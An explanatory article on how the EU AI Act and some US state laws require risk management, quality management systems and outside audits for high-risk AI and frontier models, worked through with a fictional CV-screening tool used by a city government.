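# Risk management, quality management and outside audits for high-risk AI systems and foundation models

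## What do these rules cover, and what counts as an audit?

AI safety law is a young branch of regulation that requires companies to look for harms their AI systems might cause, reduce them, and keep records that others can check. The most detailed example is the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which has been in force since August 2024, although its strictest part does not apply yet. California, New York and Illinois have since passed narrower laws on developers of the most advanced models.

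Three duties recur in these laws and in proposals for new ones, though not every law imposes all three. Article 9 of the AI Act requires a *risk management system*, a continuous, documented process of finding, estimating, reducing and re-checking the risks of an AI system. Article 17 requires a *quality management system* (QMS), the policies, procedures and assigned responsibilities an organisation uses to make sure its products keep meeting requirements. The third duty is a check by an outside body. "Risk" in the Act means the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and *residual risk* is what remains after a company has taken every measure.

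### Risky uses and powerful models

A *high-risk AI system* is one that a law singles out for strict duties because of its use. For example, a document-ranking program used for recipes becomes high-risk when its maker sells it for ranking job applicants.

*Article 6* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. In the first, the system is a product covered by EU safety legislation, or a safety component of one, and that legislation already requires an outside check before sale. This case includes many medical devices. In the second, the system's use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

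Both categories have exceptions. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. For products, an amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) or "Digital Omnibus on AI", excluded AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exclusion would presumably cover software that shortens the wait for a lift, but not software that decides whether the doors may close.

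Many such systems rely on a *general-purpose AI model*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. "Foundation model" is the older and broader term. Because such a model has no single use to judge, EU lawmakers classified models by capability. They used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a proxy for capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 operations, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Under the Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to match or exceed the most advanced models. It then counts as a model *with systemic risk*, which brings heavier duties. The Commission can also decide to put a model below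 the 10^25 threshold in this class.

US state laws define a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a *frontier developer* as a company that trains one. Most of the obligations in Illinois's law apply to "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenues above $500 million, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains.

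Counting operations is useful because a developer can do it before anyone has tested the model. But better training methods get more capability out of the same number of operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. The European Commission presents 10^25 operations as a way to capture the most advanced current models, which only a handful of companies make, and the Act requires the Commission to move the threshold when algorithms and hardware improve.

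### Who is who: a bank and its credit tool

Suppose a bank buys a program that scores loan applicants. A software firm sells the program under its own name and built it on a language model licensed from a third company.

In EU law, the *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The chain therefore has two providers: the third company is the provider of a general-purpose model, and the software firm is the provider of an AI system. That system is high-risk because point 5(b) of Annex III covers tools that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. The bank is the *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. If the bank had written the scoring program itself and put it to use under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

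The software firm has most of the duties. Under the division in the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*, it must run a quality management system and put the tool through a conformity assessment before selling it, while the bank is responsible for correct use, human oversight, monitoring and, in some cases, telling the people affected. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a published commentary on the Act, notes that anyone who uses a system to judge creditworthiness, including the bank, must also first assess its impact on fundamental rights.

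A firm that builds a product on another company's model is responsible for the product, even though it did not make the model and may not be able to inspect it. The amended Act therefore requires the firm and its model supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give.

Which of a bank's AI systems count as high-risk is less clear than the example suggests. The Commission was required to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, and William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that a draft came out on 19 May.

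The US laws use the everyday word "developer" for a company that builds AI. Under the Illinois law, only the company that trained the language model could be a frontier developer, not the software firm or the bank.

### Four checks that people call audits

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, someone might run several thousand old loan applications through the credit tool and count how often it would have refused people who repaid, separately for women and for men. This measures the gap between the two groups, but someone still has to decide whether a gap of, say, three percentage points is tolerable, based on a law, a standard or a company's own limit.

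An *audit of a management system* examines how an organisation works. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes an audit as gathering relevant information about something and judging objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. At the software firm, the auditor would read the procedure for bias testing, ask who signs off the results, and check a sample of records to see whether anyone followed the procedure, but may never run the credit tool. Familiar examples are audits against ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), from the former international association of accreditation bodies, mentions both standards.

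In the AI Act, a *conformity assessment* is the procedure that shows, before sale, that a particular high-risk system meets the Act's requirements for such systems. Providers may assess some systems themselves but need an outside body for others. The term causes confusion because ISO and IEC use it for almost any demonstration that something meets stated requirements, including testing and auditing.

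An *audit of compliance with a law* determines whether a company has done what the law requires. The Illinois law of July 2026 requires one every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as the law's significant step beyond those of California and New York. The duties being audited can be very different from the properties of a model. For example, large developers in Illinois must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). An auditor could use emails and timestamps to check whether a developer met that deadline.

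These checks overlap. A conformity assessment usually draws on evaluations, and for AI inside regulated products, the amended Act requires it to include an assessment of the provider's quality management system. A compliance auditor may check whether a developer ran the evaluations it promised in its *frontier AI framework*, the published document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. But passing one check is weak evidence about another. The credit tool could do well in a bias test even if the firm has no procedure for repeating the test after an update. A firm could also have an excellent procedure on paper and still sell a tool that no outsider has tested.

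### First, second and third parties

It also matters who does the checking. ISO/IEC distinguish three positions, and the US standards agency NIST describes them in much the same way.

In a *first-party* check, the maker examines its own product or organisation. This includes work by a consultant whom the maker hires and controls, even if it is called an "external review". A *second-party* check comes from someone with an interest as a user, such as the bank's own specialists testing the credit tool before the bank pays for it. ISO and IEC also put regulators in this group, on the view that they represent users, though most people would not classify them this way. A *third-party* check comes from a body that is independent of the maker and has no user interest in the product. In a *third-party audit* of an AI developer, such a body examines whether the developer's claims are true and whether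 the developer meets set criteria.

This vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and separately defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An audit firm that nobody else controls may still not be impartial if it is lenient with a client it hopes to keep.

After a successful check, the checker usually issues a written statement. A maker's statement about its own product is a *declaration*. A third party's statement about a product, process, person or organisation is *certification*. *Accreditation* is a third party's statement that a checker, such as a laboratory or certification body, is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. If the software firm holds a certificate for its quality management system, the relevant accreditation is that of the body that issued the certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment*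 makes clear that ISO does not certify anyone, so an "ISO certificate" always comes from another organisation. None of these statements is a legal guarantee, and the body that issued one can suspend or withdraw it.

*European product act* (Ashton, 2026) explains that accreditation in the EU is a public task, not a commercial one. Under EU law, a *notified body* is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments.

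### The product-safety method behind the AI Act

The AI Act follows a method that the EU already uses for toys, lifts and some two dozen other kinds of product. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* describes the 2008 template for such laws and lists the AI Act among those that follow it. Legislators write general requirements. According to *The 'New Approach'* by CEN, one of the European standards bodies, these requirements set the results a product must achieve and leave the technical solution to the supplier. At the Commission's request, the standards bodies then write *harmonised standards* that fill in the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Before sale, the product goes through a conformity assessment, and the provider then puts the CE mark on it. After sale,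 national market surveillance authorities look for products that break the rules and can have them taken off the market.

The method depends on standards being ready in time, and for AI they were not. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) reports that consultations also found delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk rules start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were ready, with final dates by which the rules would start regardless. The legislators adopted only the final dates. Surveillance after sale is also limited. Ashton reports that 102 products were checked per million inhabitants in 2024, across all kinds of goods, which the Commission itself calls insufficient. The framework also concentrates on when a product first reaches the market. The Commission's 2022 evaluation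 identified this as a difficulty for repaired and recycled goods, and it is surely a bigger one for software that its maker keeps updating.

### Timeline

- April 2021: the European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 13 June 2024: the European Parliament and the Council sign it.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 February 2025: its first bans on certain AI practices begin to apply.
- 2 August 2025: duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
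- September 2025: California enacts a transparency law for frontier developers.
- 19 November 2025: the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- December 2025: New York's governor signs a law similar to California's.
- 6 July 2026: Illinois becomes the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028.
- 27 July 2026: the Omnibus enters into force and postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
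- 2 August 2026: most of the AI Act's transparency duties begin to apply, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine.
- 2 December 2026: new EU bans begin to apply to AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

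## How must developers and users of a high-risk system manage its risks?

The AI Act puts more of this work on providers than on deployers. Article 9 requires providers to run a risk management system for as long as the product is in use. Article 26 gives deployers a shorter list of duties, many of which depend on the provider's instructions, and Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights. For hiring tools, these duties apply from 2 December 2027. A provider who wants to sell a compliant product on that day has to start well before, because Article 9 requires testing before sale.

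The discussion below uses a fictional example with invented but plausible numbers. A software firm (the provider) sells a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant and shortlists the highest scorers for interview. A city government (the deployer) uses it to sort 20,000 job applications a year.

### What the provider must do

The first step in the European Commission's *Article 9* is to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system for its intended purpose. Fundamental rights include those in the EU's Charter. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) mentions rights as varied as data protection, non-discrimination and the right to a fair trial.

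The obvious worry with a CV tool is discrimination. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), usually called prEN 18228, links each harm to a hazard, a "risk scenario" and a "hazardous situation". For example, the firm might record that few people in the training data had taken a career break (the hazard), so the model learns to score breaks low (the risk scenario). A qualified accountant then applies after returning from parental leave (the hazardous situation), and she gets no interview (the harm). Because more women than men take long parental leave, a model can discriminate by sex even without data on applicants' sex.

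Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the city's job advertisement sets an unlawful age limit, the firm is not responsible, because no change to the software would remove that limit.

Next, the provider estimates and evaluates the risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under the definition in prEN 18228, misuse can be intentional or unintentional. For example, a recruiter might stop reading any application below the cutoff, or a manager might run firefighters' applications through a model that learned from office jobs. The drafting of Article 9 is slightly odd here, because the step that requires risk management measures refers only to risks under intended use. But a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce the risks identified throughout the process, so a firm that ignored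 misuse would have a weak defence.

Suppose the firm runs the tool on applications from 4,000 men and 4,000 women whom experienced recruiters had rated as qualified. The tool leaves 12% of the men (480) and 18% of the women (720) off the shortlist.

An estimate like this goes out of date once customers start using the product. Article 72 therefore requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, which is called *post-market monitoring*. Article 9 requires them to evaluate any further risks that the data reveal. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a template for the monitoring plan, but the Digital Omnibus on AI removed its power to do so, so that providers could fit the plan to their own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for hiring tools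 start.

The provider then has to act on the risks, in a set order:

1. It eliminates or reduces them through design and development, as far as technically feasible. The firm removes the length of career breaks from the model's inputs, adds CVs of people who returned from leave, and retrains the model.
2. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds mitigation and control measures as appropriate. The firm makes the tool send every application just below the cutoff to a recruiter.
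3. It informs deployers and, where appropriate, trains them. The firm writes in the manual that nobody has tested the tool on firefighters, and runs a course for the city's recruiters.

The order makes sense because a design change works even if nobody reads the manual. The provider must also consider how much knowledge and training it can expect the deployer to have, so a warning that only a statistician could follow would be of little use to a city's personnel office.

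After these measures, both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system have to be acceptable. The overall risk matters because several small risks can affect the same person. For example, an applicant with a career break, a foreign degree and a disability could lose a few points for each.

Suppose the redesigned tool misses 11.5% of qualified men and 13% of qualified women. If 3,000 of each apply to the city each year, it leaves out 345 men and 390 women, or 735 people. If recruiters find 300 of them by rereading the applications just below the cutoff, 435 are still left out. The firm has to decide whether a result like this is acceptable, and Article 9 gives no number to compare it with.

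Article 9 requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider defined beforehand. The firm could require that the tool miss at most 15% of the qualified applicants of either sex. It could also require that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the sexes' miss rates (roughly, the range of true gaps that fit the test result) stay below three percentage points. The first version fails both requirements. When the firm tests the new version on the same number of people, the gap is 1.5 points, with an interval from about 0.1 to 2.9, so it passes narrowly.

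Providers may test the system at any suitable time during development, including in real-world conditions, but always before sale. They must also consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which would matter here if the city used the tool for apprenticeships.

### The requirements that serve as measures

Articles 10 to 15 contain six sets of requirements that every high-risk system must meet, and most of the firm's measures will be ways of meeting them.

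| Article | What it requires, in outline | What it could mean for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 10: data | Relevant and sufficiently representative data, and a search for biases | More CVs from people who took career breaks |
| 11: technical documentation | A file, ready before sale, that shows how the system complies | An explanation of why the firm chose a three-point limit |
| 12: record-keeping | Automatic logs of events | A record of each score and each time a recruiter overruled it |
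| 13: information for deployers | Instructions on purpose, accuracy and known risks | A warning about jobs on which nobody has tested the tool |
| 14: human oversight | A design that lets people understand, overrule and stop the system | A button that puts an applicant back on the shortlist |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Consistent performance and resistance to errors and attacks | A filter for hidden text that applicants add to raise their scores |

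Article 9 helps the provider decide how far to go in meeting each requirement, and obliges it to consider how the requirements interact, since they can conflict. Removing career breaks as an input to the model might make it fairer but slightly less accurate. Detailed logs help an investigator, but they also contain personal data.

Bias testing has a similar problem because testers need to know who belongs to an ethnic minority or has an illness, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus moved the existing exception for providers of high-risk systems into a new Article 4a and extended it to others, including deployers. The firm may use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must strictly control access to the data, pass them to nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias.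 The city may now run the same kind of check on its own applicants, but this article does not require it to.

### What the deployer must do

Before the city switches the tool on, it must check, as a public authority, that the tool is listed in the EU's database of high-risk systems. If the tool is not listed, the city must not use it and must inform the seller. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires employers to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The city must tell applicants too, because deployers must inform the people about whom a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions.

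The city must follow the firm's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. Authority is probably the hardest of these to provide in practice. A recruiter who needs a manager's signature to overrule a score and has 400 applications to process by Friday will rarely overrule one. Where the city controls the tool's input data, it must also make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.

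While using the tool, the city must monitor it and keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Discrimination often shows up only in a year or more of decisions, so six months is a short time for detecting it.

Suppose that after four months the city's recruiters have overruled 9% of the tool's rejections of people with degrees from EU universities, but 27% of its rejections of people with degrees from elsewhere. If this gives the city reason to think that the tool endangers fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the firm and the national market surveillance authority. The firm then repeats its risk evaluation with the new data. Immediate notice is required for a "serious incident", which includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights,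 so proven discrimination could qualify.

This arrangement relies on the city noticing problems with the tool. The firm learns which applicants the recruiters restored only if the city tells it, and a city whose recruiters never overrule the tool would have no restorations to report.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. AI for critical infrastructure is generally exempt. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations provide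 such services.

The city must therefore carry out an assessment. Under the Article's wording, a private hospital that uses the same tool to hire nurses probably must as well. A supermarket chain does not have to, even if it rejects ten times as many applicants.

In its assessment, the city describes the hiring process in which it will use the tool and states how often and for how long it will do so. It uses what the firm has told it to identify the groups the tool is likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. It explains who will oversee the tool and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. For example, it might promise that a recruiter who never saw the score will reread any rejected application within ten days of a complaint.

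Unlike Article 9, Article 27 does not require the risks to be judged acceptable. The city has to describe the risks and its plans, send the results to the market surveillance authority, and update the information when circumstances change. It may reuse earlier assessments of similar cases. The Omnibus also lets it copy or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, a separate assessment under EU data protection law.

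In November 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, released a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Deployers will have to use the questionnaire once the AI Office has finished it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act*, a legal analysis of the duty on public-sector deployers, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum and that national governments may require more. The provider's duties, by contrast, are the same across the EU so that products can circulate freely.

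### When a deployer becomes the provider

A deployer can also end up with all of the provider's duties. Under Article 25, this happens when an organisation puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The city would become a provider if it rebranded the CV tool and offered it to neighbouring towns, and probably also if it retrained the model on its own staff records in a way the firm had not planned for.

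The easiest way to become a provider by accident is to use a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose such as hiring. A personnel officer does this by pasting 200 CVs into an office assistant and asking for the best ten.

In some such cases the chatbot's maker would already have a provider's duties. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the whole presentation of a product is relevant. William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to exclude high-risk uses if the marketing and examples effectively promote them.

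When responsibility does pass to the city, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing where relevant. But the original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, in which case the city would have all of a provider's duties with very little of the original provider's information.

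### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable but does not specify who decides whether it is. Initially the provider decides, and it also pays for any further reduction in risk. The Act does not require an outside body to check a hiring tool before sale, whereas New York City requires an independent bias audit. Critics often object that the people who bear the risk have no say in how much of it is acceptable. Some legal scholars add that the provider is judging something it cannot measure, because a risk to a right is not a quantity in the way that a risk of electric shock is.

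The point about measurement is partly right. Anyone with the data can count the qualified women whom a tool rejects. But the severity of a harm, such as losing an interview for having had a child, is harder to measure, and even its probability can be ambiguous. Gasiola and colleagues note that a forecast of a 40% chance of rain can mean different things, depending on which event the forecaster is counting.

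The CV tool, which wrongly rejects 13% of qualified women, has the same ambiguity. If a woman applies to ten employers that use ten unrelated tools, each with this error rate, the chance that all ten wrongly reject her is less than one in 700 million. If all ten use the same tool with the same settings for similar jobs, the chance stays close to 13%, because the tool makes the same mistake about her CV each time. A provider that reports only the error rate per application misses the worse harm, which is that every employer can wrongly reject the same woman.

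One response is to drop numeric scores. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) proposes a method for EU-funded research projects. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), it rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numbers or averaging across rights. A tool with a low risk to privacy and a very high risk to non-discrimination is therefore not rated "medium" overall. The method is advice, not official guidance, and somebody still has to decide which level is too high.

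Gasiola and colleagues think measuring risk is compatible with protecting rights. They read the Act as weighing a system's harm against its purpose. For instance, it bans emotion recognition at work except for medical and safety reasons. They propose prioritizing severity, which seems sensible because multiplying probability by severity can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a frequent nuisance. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers who choose their own measurement method use it to make their systems look less risky.

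The firm's test shows how easy this would be. The firm required the upper end of the confidence interval to stay below three points, and the tool passed with 4,000 people of each sex. If the firm had instead required the test to find no statistically significant gap between men and women, which sounds just as strict, the tool would have failed, because the interval from 0.1 to 2.9 excludes zero. With only 2,000 people of each sex and the same error rates, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 3.5, so the tool would pass the second rule and fail the first. A firm could therefore improve its chances under the second rule by testing fewer people.

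The draft standard prEN 18228 partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. It has separate sections on criteria for individual residual risks, criteria for the overall residual risk, and management's policy for setting these criteria. An auditor could therefore ask to see the criteria and check when the provider wrote them and whether it followed them.

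But the draft states that it does not specify acceptable levels of risk. Its annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights is "informative", meaning it offers guidance but adds no requirements. So the standard would make it harder for a firm to move its limit after a bad test result, but would do much less to stop a firm from openly setting a lenient limit from the start.

The draft standard is also not in force. The Finnish standards body SFS (2026) took comments on it until 9 July, and according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the public enquiry in Germany ran until 11 November. Until the EU's Official Journal cites a final version, following the standard creates no legal presumption of compliance. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry's outcome was positive. Comments from the enquiry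 would then wait for the next version. Skipping the vote saves time, but a well-founded objection to the rights annex might have no effect on the first edition.

Because the law leaves so much to the standard, it also matters who writes it. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined how the Commission keeps this work transparent and accountable. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but two days later the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for improvements.

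Before the Act was final, legal scholars Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk was unworkable. They supported amendments that would bring in reasonableness, costs and benefits, more stakeholder involvement and guidance from regulators.

The final text did only part of this. It limits the duty to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce, and it requires design changes only as far as they are technically feasible. It does not mention weighing costs against benefits or require the provider to consult people who might be harmed. Article 9 also leaves unclear whether a provider may compare its system with the people it replaces. If the city's recruiters overlooked 20% of qualified applicants before they had the tool, they missed 1,200 people a year, and the tool's 735 looks like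 an improvement. The tool may still miss more people than the best one on the market.

The provider's freedom has limits. It cannot accept, on applicants' behalf, more discrimination than equality law allows. National authorities can also overrule it after sale. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that they should be able to suspend or prohibit the marketing of a system that presents risks to fundamental rights. This power is a real check, but it comes late and depends on an authority learning about the problem.

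The objection that providers judge their own risks seems stronger than the objection that nobody can measure those risks. A regulator could answer much of the first objection by publishing limits, or at least worked examples, for common uses such as hiring. In May 2026, Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the Commission would also issue guidelines on complying with the high-risk obligations. Those guidelines would be a good place for such examples.

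### Risk to people and risk to the organisation

Many companies already have a risk management programme, often built on ISO 31000, an international guideline for organisations of any kind. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) quotes the guideline's definition of risk management, "coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". The guideline focuses on the organisation and its objectives, so a risk can be anything from a lawsuit to a missed sales target.

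Article 9 is about harm to other people. The draft standard for it comes from product safety and takes some of its vocabulary from medical device standards. It expressly excludes the management of risks to organisations themselves.

Article 9 and ISO 31000 can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the firm's lawyers put the yearly chance of a discrimination claim at 5% and its cost at €200,000. The expected loss is €10,000 a year, which is low because rejected applicants rarely find out why they were rejected and rarely sue. If fixing the bias costs €60,000 a year, a firm that considers only its own losses will leave the bias in place. This calculation does not settle the matter under Article 9, which is concerned with the risk to applicants. ISO 31000 would allow the firm to make fairness one of its objectives but would not require it.

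Two newer documents fall somewhere in between. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary and written for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It has four functions:

- *Govern* assigns responsibility and builds the policies and habits that the rest depends on.
- *Map* establishes the context of a system and what could go wrong in it.
- *Measure* analyses and tracks those risks with numbers or other methods.
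- *Manage* ranks the risks and acts on them.

NIST's framework covers harm to people and the environment as well as to the organisation, so a firm that follows it would at least record the problem with career breaks. But the framework leaves the tolerable level of risk to the organisation and the rules that apply to it. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also requires organisations to assess how AI systems affect individuals and society. Outside bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

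A firm with either of these in place will already have people in charge of risk, a list of risks and a habit of reviewing them, all of which help it meet Article 9. It would still need to apply Article 9's order of measures to each product, test against limits it set beforehand and judge the residual risk of every hazard.

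## What must a quality management system contain?

Article 9 deals with one product at a time. The firm that sells the CV tool might meet it only because one careful data scientist wrote down the three-point limit, ran the bias test and refused to release the first version. If she left and nobody else knew about the limit, the good practice would end. Article 17 addresses this by requiring written policies, procedures and instructions for everyone who works on the firm's high-risk systems.

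Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements, in points (a) to (m). CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), explains what they could mean in practice. The final version, published in July 2026, numbers its clauses differently. Under the draft, all the AI systems covered by a quality management system must share its documentation, while each product has its own technical file. If the firm also sells a tool that ranks staff for promotion, one bias-testing procedure can cover both products, with a separate limit for each.

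The examples below continue the fictional case of the CV tool and show what an auditor might ask the firm for.

### Compliance strategy and change control

Point (a) requires a strategy for complying with the Act, including how the firm will carry out the conformity assessment and manage changes to its products. Point (e) requires the firm to state which technical standards it will apply and how it will meet any requirement that harmonised standards do not fully cover.

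An auditor would ask for a register that matches each legal requirement with a standard or an in-house method, and with proof that the method works. A register that still lists August 2026 as the start date of the rules for hiring tools is out of date, because the Omnibus changed that date.

Change control matters a great deal for software because providers keep updating it. A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It requires a new conformity assessment. The draft lets providers describe some changes in advance, along with the data, test methods and limits they will use. The firm could do this for its model's monthly retraining.

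An auditor could check this by picking five updates from the software's version history and looking in the change log for each one and the reason someone judged it minor. Picking them from the change log would miss any update that nobody logged.

### Design, testing, data and risk management

Points (b) and (c) cover procedures for designing the product and controlling its quality during development. Point (d) covers tests before, during and after development, and how often the firm repeats them.

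Under the draft, the firm must turn its legal duties into unambiguous, verifiable product requirements. For example, "the tool misses at most 15% of qualified applicants of either sex" would qualify, while "the tool should be fair" would be too vague. An auditor could trace the first requirement from the risk file to the test plan, the test result and the signed release approval, and check that the dates are in that order.

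Point (f) covers data management, from acquiring and labelling data to storing and deleting them. The auditor might ask where the training CVs came from, what instructions the recruiters had when they labelled applicants "qualified", and whether the firm deleted the CVs it no longer needed. Point (g) adds the whole risk management system required by Article 9.

The draft is weaker on consulting the people affected. One example calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about tools that recruit or manage workers. But the clause it illustrates only recommends that providers consider consultation, so an auditor could not fail a provider for skipping consultation.

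### Monitoring, incidents and communication

Point (h) requires a system for post-market monitoring, point (i) requires procedures for reporting serious incidents, and point (j) requires procedures for communicating with authorities, notified bodies, customers and others.

When a provider cannot detect faults without the deployer's help, the draft requires the provider to include monitoring requirements in the instructions for use if they are necessary to reduce risk. The firm could ask the city to report every three months how often recruiters overruled the tool, broken down by group. The firm would then rely less on the city to report problems unprompted, although it would still need the city to send the figures.

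The draft also sets out the deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The provider has at most two days if critical infrastructure is involved, ten if someone has died and 15 in other cases. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

An auditor could compare the incident log with the firm's customer support emails. Suppose the city wrote on 3 May that the tool had rejected every applicant over 60, with evidence that this was unlawful discrimination, and the firm reported it on 9 June, 22 days after the 18 May deadline. The auditor would then ask whether the support staff had learned what counts as a serious incident.

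### Records, resources and accountability

Point (k) requires record-keeping. Under Article 18 of the Act, providers must keep the technical documentation and the quality system's documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market. The draft also requires the firm to link each version of a product to its documents. If an applicant sues in 2029 over a rejection in 2028, the firm should be able to identify the version that scored her and find its test results. An auditor can check this by picking any past date and asking the firm to find the version in use and its test results.

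Point (l) covers resources, including security of supply. The firm would need a plan in case its supplier withdraws the language model that the CV tool uses. The draft also requires criteria for choosing suppliers and records of how those suppliers perform.

Point (m) requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff. The draft assigns approval of risk control measures to a specific role. A firm may outsource the work but remains responsible for it. An occasion when the responsible person delayed a release is better evidence than an organisation chart, which is easy to draw. If that person has not delayed a release in five years, either the products were very good or the person has little real authority.

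### EN 18286 and its Annex ZA

The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that the European standards bodies adopted the final standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A provider that follows the standard is therefore now presumed to comply, more than a year before the rules for hiring tools start.

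The draft had seven main clauses. The first four covered the system and its documents, the duties of top management, planning, and support such as staff and training. The fifth, "product realization", ran from the first idea for a product to its instructions for use. The sixth dealt with suppliers, changes, monitoring and incidents after release, and the seventh with regular reviews of whether the whole system works.

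The standard's legal effect depends on Annex ZA, a table that matches the standard's clauses to articles of the Act. In the draft, the table covered all thirteen points of Article 17(1), the post-market monitoring duty in Article 72, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires technical documentation before sale. For point (g), it added the condition that the provider must use a risk management system that complies with Article 9. It did not cover Article 17(2), on proportionality.

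The presumption of conformity from EN 18286 concerns the provider's organisation, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates the standard's effect in saying that it "changes everything". The firm still has to show by other means that the CV tool meets Articles 9 to 15. It cannot yet rely on prEN 18228, the companion standard for risk management, which was still a draft in November 2026.

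Following EN 18286 is also voluntary. A provider may design its own quality management system, but then it has to prove that the system meets Article 17, because it doesn't benefit from a presumption of conformity.

### Why an ISO certificate is not enough

Many providers already have a certified management system. The three most relevant international standards overlap with EN 18286 but have different purposes.

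| Standard | Written for | Main aim | What a provider would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Any organisation | Meeting customers' expectations and applicable law | Procedures that protect people who are not customers |
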